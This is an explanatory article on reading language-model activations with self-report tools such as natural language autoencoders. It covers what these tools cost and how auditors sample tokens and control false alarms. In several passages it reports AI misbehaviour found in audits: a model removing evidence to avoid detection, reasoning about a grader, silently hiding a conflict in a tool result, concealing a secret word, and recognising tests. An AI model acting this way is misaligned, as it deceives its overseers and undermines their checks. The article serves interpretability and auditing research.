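# The cost of explaining model activations in natural language, and the limits of doing it at scale

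## Activations, and how a model is made to describe its own

Activation verbalization is a family of techniques for turning a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary text. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Activations encode much of what the model has inferred about a text, such as its topic, likely author or likely next word, but people cannot read them directly. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make them readable by feeding them back into a language model and having it describe what they encode.

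A model produces thousands of activations whenever it processes text, but a written explanation of just one can take several hundred tokens. Anyone who wants to study a long conversation this way has to choose which activations to explain, how much computation to use on each, and how far to trust the results. These choices depend on how the explanation techniques work.

### Tokens, layers and activations

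Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," becomes roughly ten tokens, including the comma and the line break that follows it. Each token's place in the sequence is called its token position.

The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the process like this:

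$$h^0 = Ex, \qquad \hat{h}^{\ell} = \text{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell}$$

Here $E$ maps the tokens $x$ to their starting vectors. MSA is attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vectors, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a projection turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

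An activation is the vector a model produces at one token position after one layer. The open model Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so ten tokens give 800 activations of several thousand numbers each. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activation at "carrot" cannot draw on the later words about grabbing, while the activation at the line break can draw on the whole line.

An activation can also hold information that isn't in the text so far, which is one reason activations are worth reading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second.

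### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The oldest tool for interpreting activations is the probe, a small classifier that tests them for one property chosen in advance. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. To build one that detects animals, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without animals, labels them, and fits $w$ and $b$. After that, each test takes very little computation. But somebody has to think of the property first, and few people would train a probe for "about to rhyme on rabbit" unless they already suspected it. They also have to find labelled examples. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this approach scales badly when there are many categories or the categories are unknown.

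A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each direction is a feature. Features don't come with names, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that strongly activate a feature and guess what they have in common. A feature label is a short text that records this guess, and anyone can reuse it wherever the feature is active. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes this procedure for a close relative of the SAE, whose features included some for particular words, such as "rabbit", and some for upcoming outputs, such as one that leads the model to name a capital city.

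The dictionary also limits the method, since an SAE can express an activation only as a mixture of items it has learned. Verbalization does not use a dictionary. Instead, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, "an English description takes the place of the code."

### What counts as a self-report

A self-report here is an explanation of a model's activations written by that model or by a trained copy of it. The model writing the explanation receives the activation itself as input, unlike a chatbot that is simply asked what it was thinking.

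When a user asks a model in conversation how it reached an answer, the model writes a plausible continuation of the transcript, which need not match the computation that produced the answer. For example, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, Claude adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the exact result, but describes a different process when asked to explain its reasoning.

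*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives two reasons to prefer reading an activation over asking the model a follow-up question. A follow-up question lets the model reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time. It also relies on the model to answer honestly, and the model may be deceptive.

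The first reason is weaker than it looks because a copy that sees only one activation, though it has less to work with, is still a full language model and can reason. In its summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic describes a hypothetical model whose activations encode several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A second model trained to read those activations might infer this from the facts and report it as though the first model had inferred it. Probes and SAEs are much simpler operations, so they are less able to make such inferences.

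### Reading an activation with an untrained copy

The first methods needed no training. They rely on a language model's ability to repeat or summarize a message in its prompt. SelfIE puts an activation where the message would be.

Chen and colleagues write a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder token. They run a second copy of the model on this prompt and, at a chosen early layer, replace the vector at the placeholder with the activation they want to read. The copy then generates text as usual. With LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they repeated the placeholder five times and made the swap at layer 3. For the carrot line, one would take the activation at the line break, insert it at the placeholder, and check whether the generated text mentions a rabbit.

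They tested the method on synthetic text games in which an object ends up in one of two states, for instance open or closed. The copy's answers recovered 60 to 80 percent of the information about these states, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. That is respectable for a method with no training data. The copy also had a habit of carrying on past the point where the activation had anything to contribute. Given an activation for Mount Everest, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the second half of that sentence could come from the copy's general knowledge. So Chen and colleagues score each generated token by how much more probable it becomes when the activation is present:

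$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ the text so far. A token with a score near zero would have appeared anyway.

Patchscopes, which appeared around the same time, generalizes the idea. The user chooses a target prompt, a position in it, a target model, a layer of that model, and a function that maps the activation into the target's space (often the identity function, which leaves the activation unchanged). Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a description of an entity to follow a model as it processed the last token of "Alexander the Great". In the early layers, the output was about Great Britain and then the Great Depression. It was about Alexander only in later layers. The target model can also be larger than the one under study, but then the result is not strictly a self-report.

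Their paper cautions that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own, so the output shows what a model can decode from the activation, which may be more than the activation contains. This caution also applies to all later work.

### Activation oracles

An untrained copy often reads the activation in its prompt badly, which is unsurprising because it has never been given one before. The next step was to train it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) built on LatentQA, earlier work that trains models to answer questions about activations, and widened the range of questions.

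The input to an activation oracle has three parts: the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question in plain English. For the carrot line the question might be "What word will the next line end on?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

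The fraction removes the activation's length and keeps its direction, and the factor in front scales the result to the length of the vector already there. This lets one oracle accept activations from any layer without recalibration. Earlier work had replaced the vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold over training, so they switched to addition.

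The training data came to about a million examples of three types. In 600,000 of them, the oracle has to predict the tokens just before or just after the place where the activations came from. These examples can be made from any text, so the supply is practically unlimited. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", adapted from seven existing classification datasets. The remaining 64,000 come from conversations in which the target model had a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about how the assistant behaves.

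None of this involves secrets, but some of the tests do. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, before that fine-tuning. It named the word correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. It does not indicate which answers are guesses, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

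Two problems remain. First, someone has to know the right answer to every training question, which restricts training to cases where the answer is visible in the source text or in an instruction. Second, someone has to decide what to ask. A question about rhymes assumes that rhymes are worth asking about, and it gives the oracle a hint it can use to guess the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

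A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither the questions nor the answer key. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must have contained the information needed to do so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this process a round trip.

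The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt to explain a vector, with a placeholder where the vector goes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to length 1, multiply it by a constant, and substitute it for the placeholder's embedding, before the first layer. The verbalizer then writes its explanation. The constant matters, and for open models the researchers suggest roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation comes from, which is much larger than the length of an ordinary token embedding. They suspect, though they have not studied this carefully, that a large vector passes through the early layers mostly intact until it reaches layers that can use it.

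The reconstructor is a copy of the model that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the explanation inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Because of the removed layers, the reconstructor is smaller than the verbalizer. kitft's *NLA Models* lists 71 billion parameters for the released Llama-3.3-70B verbalizer and 47 billion for its reconstructor.

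Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \| h - AR(z) \|_2^2 \right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation, $AV$ the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The size of this loss means little by itself, so results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

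$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \| h - \bar{h} \|_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training makes little progress on this objective if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never been trained on a later-layer activation in place of a token, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text so far. Their instructions are rather leading, since they ask Opus to name the four or five features a language model would rely on to predict what comes next, and to end with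 the role of the final token. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically raises the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. For each activation in a batch, the verbalizer writes one or more explanations, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. The smaller the error between that vector and the original activation, the higher the reward, and the update makes well-rewarded explanations more likely. Reinforcement learning is used because an explanation consists of discrete, sampled words, so the error can't be backpropagated through the text to the verbalizer as it could be within a single network. The reconstructor doesn't have this problem, so it learns by ordinary regression in the same step. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting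 too far from normal language.

By the end, the NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Other models reached similar values. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card of a released verbalizer for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, reports 0.752 on the training data. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that FVE rose from 53 percent at the start of reinforcement learning to around 78 percent after 800 steps.

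Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the carrot verse. Paraphrased and shortened, the explanation at the line break describes a humorous verse that is building to a punchline about an animal. It describes the style as playful children's poetry and the character as probably a rabbit that steals or eats carrots. Its last paragraph covers the final token and lists possible endings, such as a line about a hungry rabbit, with "habit" as another rhyme.

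The explanation mentions the rabbit a full line early. But it also gives "rabbit" as the final token, when the line ends in "it", and quotes a phrase about wearing a white jacket that, as Anthropic notes, does not occur in the text. Such false claims, presented as if the verbalizer had read them from the activation, are called confabulations. The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not that text is true or even readable. In early runs without the supervised start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE went up.

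The layout of the explanations also comes from training. Opus wrote its summaries in short paragraphs that discussed the last token at the end, and the verbalizers kept that format. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the released open NLAs they host tend to write three paragraphs, two on the wider context and one on the token itself.

### Why the text comes one token at a time

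Oracles and NLAs have one thing in common that matters a great deal for the budget: a language model writes their output, and a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole explanation is a product of steps,

$$p(z \mid h) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, h)$$

and each step depends on the tokens before it. The verbalizer cannot work out its fortieth token until it has settled on the thirty-ninth. Every token therefore takes another pass through the model.

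A model can read a text in a single pass because all the tokens are already known. One pass over the carrot line therefore yields the target model's activations at every position and layer, and the reconstructor likewise reads a finished explanation in one pass. A probe adds one multiplication and a sum to the target's own pass, and an SAE adds a matrix multiplication or two. Even a short answer from an oracle takes several passes, which, as Anthropic notes, takes more compute than producing the activation did.

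The gap is far wider for an NLA, which generates around 500 tokens per activation, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Explaining the carrot line at all ten positions, at a single layer, would take about 5,000 generated tokens. The ten explanations don't depend on each other, so a lab with enough hardware can produce them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

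## Estimating the cost before generating any explanations

The arithmetic for the carrot line works for any text, and it is worth doing first because the answer often rules out explaining everything. The total cost covers writing the explanations, judging them, and training the verbalizer:

$$C = P \cdot L \cdot S \cdot (T c + j) + C_{\text{train}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of token positions, $L$ the number of layers, $S$ the number of explanations sampled for each activation, and $T$ the number of tokens in an explanation. Generating a token costs $c$, judging an explanation costs $j$, and training the verbalizer costs $C_{\text{train}}$. Anyone who downloads a trained verbalizer can set $C_{\text{train}}$ to zero.

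The explanation length $T$ varies a lot between verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 tokens, but the verbalizers they released for open models write much shorter explanations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that these average 130 tokens, with a maximum of 150. Explaining every position of a 10,000-token transcript once at a single layer therefore takes 1.3 million generated tokens with the released verbalizers, and 5 million at Anthropic's figure of 500 tokens per explanation.

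The number of samples per activation, $S$, and the number of layers, $L$, are easy to forget. A verbalizer samples its words, so a second explanation of the same activation can differ from the first, and an auditor may want several. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) sampled four per vector in most of their experiments. Doing the same here would raise the totals to 5.2 million and 20 million tokens. Each released NLA also reads only one layer. Covering all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B would take 104 million tokens even with a single 130-token explanation per activation, and someone would first have to train 79 more NLAs.

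Multiplying the number of tokens by a price per token gives the cost in dollars. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in a computer terminal, uses reference prices of $0.13 per million output tokens for a model with 9 billion parameters and $2.00 for one with 27 billion. These prices are only a rough guide because they are for ordinary text generation, and a service that accepts only text can't run a verbalizer, which needs a vector as input. The last row of the table below assumes $25 per million for a large proprietary model.

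| Cost of explaining 10,000 positions once | 130 tokens each | 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1.3 million | 5 million |
| 9B model, $0.13 per million | $0.17 | $0.65 |
| 27B model, $2.00 per million | $2.60 | $10.00 |
| Large model, assumed $25 per million | $32.50 | $125.00 |

One transcript is cheap with a small open model. The trouble starts with large models, thousands of transcripts, or both.

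### Comparing the computation with a forward pass and a probe

Prices change, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which studies how to make models answer more concisely, estimates the arithmetic in a generated response as

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 N n_{\text{out}}$$

where FLOPs are individual additions and multiplications, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens it generates. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The formula leaves out the cost of attention, which is a minor omission for texts as short as explanations.

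The target model needs about $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes. An NLA verbalizer is as large as its target, so writing an explanation of $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations, or $T$ times what it took to produce the activation. Explaining every position of a transcript at one layer therefore takes about 130 times as much computation as running the target model over it if each explanation is 130 tokens long, and about 500 times as much if each is 500 tokens long. This ratio does not depend on the size of the model.

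A linear probe computes a single dot product, which takes about 16,000 operations for a Llama-3.3-70B activation with 8,192 entries. Generating a 130-token explanation with a 70-billion-parameter verbalizer takes about 18 trillion operations, roughly a billion times as many. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the probe answers only one yes/no question. But an auditor who wants only that question answered at every position would use far less compute running the probe.

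### What batching and caching change

Generating many explanations in parallel can greatly reduce the cost, even though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. To generate a token, a GPU has to load all of the model's weights from memory, and for a single sequence this takes much longer than the arithmetic. If the GPU is working on 100 sequences, it can load the weights once and use them for all 100. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* concludes that the cost per token is proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch.

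For example, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100, a common data-center GPU, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 16 milliseconds. Generating 1.3 million tokens one at a time would take 5.8 hours, and 5 million would take more than 22. With 100 explanations in each batch, the same GPU could in principle finish in 3.5 minutes or 13 minutes. Real systems are slower, and larger batches stop helping once they reach a few hundred sequences, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. API prices usually reflect batching already, so discounting the dollar figures above for it would count the savings twice.

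Prompt caching helps less. The verbalizer's instructions are roughly a hundred tokens long and identical for every activation up to the placeholder near the end, so a server can process that part once and reuse the result. Several explanations sampled for the same activation can share the whole prompt, including the activation. Caching doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the explanation itself, so it saves up to about 40 percent of the arithmetic for an explanation of 130 tokens, but about 15 percent for one of 500. The saving in money is smaller, because providers charge less for reading tokens than for generating them.

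### The cost of reading the output

Explanations are of little use until a person or a model reads them. Ten thousand explanations of 130 tokens each come to nearly a million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 65 hours. At 500 tokens each, they would take around 250 hours. Researchers usually have another language model read them instead.

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4,705,657 explanations, one for every position in their transcripts, and had a judge model answer a yes/no question about each. At the average length they report, this required around 610 million generated tokens, plus 4.7 million calls to the judge. The largest of their four models needed up to four B200 GPUs, which are newer and more powerful than H100s.

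A judge of the same size as the verbalizer does about as much arithmetic to read an explanation as the verbalizer did to write it. Reading still costs less because the judge can process all the tokens together. At the 27B prices in *Mid-Harness*, a million input tokens cost $0.30, compared with $2.00 for output. If each judge call takes 200 tokens of input, including the question, judging 10,000 explanations adds about $0.60 to the $2.60 for writing them. Judging can cost more than writing if a large, expensive judge reads the output of a small verbalizer.

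Somebody also has to check the judge, which takes a fixed amount of human time. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a judge to detect whether explanations mention that the model is being tested, two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent. They describe designing this judge as challenging. It has to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from those that merely describe a task in the style of an exam, and if it confuses the two, the error will recur across thousands of explanations.

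### Anthropic's limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain every token with NLAs during a production run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model generates many transcripts and learns from those that score well. They also find that explaining every token of a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

The first limit is the number of forward passes. A 500-token explanation takes about 500 passes, so explaining every token the model writes during training would take about 500 times the computation used to write it. Batching wouldn't lower this ratio, since a lab already generates its training transcripts in large batches. To keep the extra computation to 10 percent of what generation takes, the lab could explain only one token in 5,000, or one in 1,300 if explanations were 130 tokens long. The researchers point out that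 probes and SAEs might scale to a whole training run because they add so little computation to each pass.

The second limit, ten thousand tokens, is best treated as one lab's rule of thumb and recalculated for each model. A few dollars and a few GPU-hours are enough to explain 10,000 positions with an open model of moderate size. The limit makes more sense for a frontier model and for an audit that covers many transcripts. At the assumed price of $25 per million tokens, explaining a thousand transcripts of ten thousand tokens each would cost $125,000, before any judging. The long transcripts common in production audits can easily exceed the limit, so Anthropic's auditors have to explain only sections of them.

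### Training an NLA

Training is a separate cost, and for a small audit it can be the largest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their Gemma-3-27B NLA raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, or 1.5 × 24 × 16 = 576 GPU-hours. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the run cost $1,440, excluding the supervised stage before it and any failed runs.

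At $2.00 per million tokens, the $1,440 training cost would pay for 720 million generated tokens. At 130 tokens per explanation, that is enough to explain every position in about 550 transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Training is therefore a small part of the total cost for someone who plans to read thousands of transcripts, but someone who plans to read only a dozen should try hard to find an existing verbalizer.

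How much would more training help? Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly linearly in the logarithm of the number of training steps $n$:

$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log n$$

Under this formula, every doubling of $n$ raises FVE by the same amount, $b \log 2$, but takes twice as many GPU-hours as the previous doubling. Suppose the final doubling in the Gemma run added 0.04 (an invented number). Going from 0.71 to 0.75 would then take another 576 GPU-hours, reaching 0.79 another 1,152, and reaching 0.83 another 2,304. The trend has to break eventually, because FVE can't exceed 1.

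A higher FVE may not even be what the auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. They averaged the results over twelve runs, covering four versions of the training recipe. During the first 100 iterations, performance improved dramatically on every test. After that, the results diverged:

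- The NLAs kept getting better, for most of training, at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to conceal and at naming a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations.
- They stopped improving at inferring the age of a blog's author and at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- They got worse at identifying the period in which a book was written and at naming a method the model might have used to solve a math problem.

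Reconstruction kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information needed for the tests with declining scores may contribute too little to reconstruction, so other details take its place in the explanation. An NLA could reconstruct an activation well by repeating the text that produced it, which would tell an auditor nothing new. For the tests that stopped improving, they suspect the activations contain little more to find.

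This result comes from one small model, and the best stopping point for a larger one could be quite different. Saving checkpoints during training and testing them on the task at hand is an inexpensive way to find it. If the task resembles dating books, the money spent on the last four fifths of a run like this one would be wasted.

### Smaller training budgets

Few groups outside the large labs can spend hundreds of GPU-hours on every model they want to study. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, used further reinforcement learning to try to make the released NLAs better at describing the difference between two models' activations. Because this took so much computation, they trained only the two smallest, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Most of Qwen's gains came within the first pass through the training data, while Gemma's results peaked between the first and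 second passes and then declined. Both results are reasons not to choose a long run by default.

Supervised training takes much less compute because the target text already exists, so the model doesn't have to write thousands of explanations to learn from. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains models to describe SAE features. Its largest runs, with 27 billion parameters, took about two hours on four A100s, an older GPU than the H100, or about 8 GPU-hours compared with 576 for the Gemma NLA. Training models with 1 or 4 billion parameters took about an hour on one GPU. The comparison with the NLA is inexact because a single feature is simpler to describe than a whole activation, but it gives an idea of how much of an NLA's training compute goes to reinforcement learning.

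People who only want answers to specific questions can also avoid most of this cost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using their trained verbalizers as a starting point for activation oracles. A simpler starting point, a model trained to reproduce the tokens just before an activation, was often competitive and took less computation to train. After two or three million training sequences, though, some oracles trained from it went back to reproducing tokens instead of answering the question.

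### Reusing a verbalizer on fine-tuned copies

It is cheapest to use a verbalizer that somebody else has already trained. Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, and Torrielli and colleagues note that training a new NLA for each copy would cost more than the audit. They tested whether the original model's verbalizer would work on the fine-tuned copy.

Torrielli and colleagues used twelve models, made by fine-tuning four open models three times each, to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" while giving hints about it. Without any further training, the verbalizers named the concealed word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. To test whether they were just picking up the word from the surrounding text, Torrielli and colleagues looked at prompts that contained none of the three words and were the same for all three copies of a model. The explanations still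 named the right word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and one of the wrong words at no more than 2.8 percent, so the verbalizers must have been detecting something that fine-tuning had put into the activations.

A hit rate of 14 percent can be enough to make an auditor suspicious, because the auditor needs to see the word only a few times. The test is fairly easy, since it involves a light form of fine-tuning and a single-word secret.

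Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how reconstruction changes when an NLA is applied to a fine-tuned copy of a model. They compared each original model with 20 copies fine-tuned to conceal a word, using neutral prompts and prompts about the word. With Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE was about 0.1 higher on the copies than on the original. With the two Gemma models, it rose slightly on neutral prompts and fell by less than 0.05, on average, on prompts about the word. With Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and 0.31 on prompts about the word. The Llama NLA's FVE was still comparable to the Qwen NLA's on the original Qwen, and in tests by Torrielli and colleagues its verbalizer could still name the concealed words.

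The original NLA was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been retrained more heavily. That model started from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, many of them code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see good transfer between different fine-tuned versions of Claude, but say they did not study it carefully.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also calculated how far fine-tuning had moved each activation, relative to the usual spread between activations. Llama's activations moved the furthest, but distance alone didn't predict the loss, since Gemma-3-27B's activations also moved a long way with little loss. Measuring the FVE directly is therefore safer. Their test used four positions in each of 20 prompts, or 80 activations per model. At 130 tokens per explanation, checking whether a verbalizer still works takes about 10,000 generated tokens,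 which is a negligible amount of compute.

### Sharing one decoder between models

Unrelated models can also share most of a verbalizer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model as the decoder for every model under study, with a small adapter for each. The adapter converts an activation into a series of vectors that the decoder can process as if they were tokens. The decoder then answers a question about them, much as an activation oracle would.

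The decoder can be smaller than the target model. When a 4-billion-parameter decoder read activations from a 12-billion-parameter model, the two training stages took 2.7 and 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 7.1 and 26.5 when the larger model read its own activations. The smaller decoder ended with a slightly higher loss on held-out data, 1.66 compared with 1.60. By the FLOPs formula, it needs a third as much computation for each token it writes, so it also reduces computation after training. To explain another model's activations, one can freeze the trained decoder and train only a new adapter. In the reported tests, this worked about as well as retraining everything, or slightly worse.

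But each adapter works for only one model and one layer, so covering many layers would still take a lot of compute. The experiments used texts of at most 64 tokens, far shorter than the transcripts in an audit. The answers were also often wrong, especially about details. Two judge models rated 64 to 70 percent of answers about specific facts at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 percent at least partly right about the details. For summaries, they rated 16 percent or fewer even partly right about the topic. For now, a shared decoder can show roughly what an activation is about using little compute, but it is too unreliable to support specific claims.

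### How much developers explain in practice

Developers use NLAs on their most capable models, but on a small scale. Bazzani and Mossing say that NLAs are common in audits before a model's release. They cite Anthropic's work on two models. With Claude Opus 4.8, researchers looked for cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader without mentioning one. With Claude Mythos Preview, explanations described the model's removal of evidence as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing do not say how many activations the auditors explained to find these cases.

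To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained only 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. At 500 tokens per explanation, this takes 25,000 generated tokens and 50 grader calls per transcript. Explaining every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take 200 times as many of each.

That sample was enough to find a pattern. Anthropic reports signs of test awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. But the sample missed some cases in a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote openly that the situation looked like a test, and the explanations detected this awareness less often than a grader that just read the transcript. Fraser-Taliente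 and colleagues think this is because the remark took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so most of the 50 random tokens came from elsewhere in it.

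## Choosing which token positions to explain

Whether 50 random tokens are enough depends on how much of the transcript would give a useful explanation. An explanation is on-task if a judge says that it concerns what the auditor is looking for, such as a sign that the model has recognized a test. Suppose a share $p$ of positions would give an on-task explanation, and the auditor explains $n$ positions at random. Each one misses with probability $1-p$, so the chance of finding at least one on-task explanation is

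$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

An auditor therefore needs 14 explanations if $p$ is 0.2, 59 if it is 0.05, and 299 if it is 0.01.

The share of tokens whose explanations reveal a behavior varies widely between behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language long before the model started writing in it, so explaining a few random positions would have been enough to detect the problem. In another case, they made a calculation tool return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave that answer, but not at the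 tokens before it. If only one token in a 500-token response reveals the behavior, an auditor who picks tokens at random has to explain 475 of them to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

The formula also assumes that the picks are independent. Random picks from the whole transcript are, but auditors often explain a run of consecutive tokens because the result is easier to follow. Neighboring positions have almost the same context, so their explanations tend to repeat each other, and if one misses, the next probably will too. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If the auditor explains $n$ positions in runs of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between positions in the same run, the sample is worth only about

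$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent picks. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented number), five runs of ten tokens are worth about nine picks, not 50. Runs are more useful after a hit, when the auditor wants to know whether a claim recurs at nearby positions.

### False alarms add up

Explaining more positions also produces more mistakes. If a share $f$ of explanations count as on-task in transcripts where the behavior is absent, and one hit is enough to flag a transcript, the probability of a false alarm is

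$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If each explanation has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a flag, 50 explanations per transcript would flag about 5 percent of these transcripts. At a 1 percent chance, they would flag about 39 percent. Finding a rare behavior takes 299 explanations, which would flag 26 percent even at the lower rate.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one hit, but will then miss more real cases. The table assumes 50 independent explanations per transcript.

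| Hits required | Flagged when the behavior is absent ($f = 0.01$) | Flagged when it is present ($p = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |
| 3 | 1% | 46% |

Doubling the number of explanations to 100 per transcript and requiring at least three hits flags 88 percent of the transcripts with the behavior and 8 percent of those without it. This is much better than requiring one hit out of 50.

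Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that mistakes exam-style text for evidence of a test will repeat the mistake throughout an exam-style transcript. Such errors affect fewer transcripts than the formula predicts, but requiring a second or third hit removes few of them.

### Anthropic's 50-token measurement

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the one-hit rule to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, excluding tool calls, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the judge accepted any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic reports signs of awareness 26 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 16 percent of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In the second test, the model never said it suspected anything.

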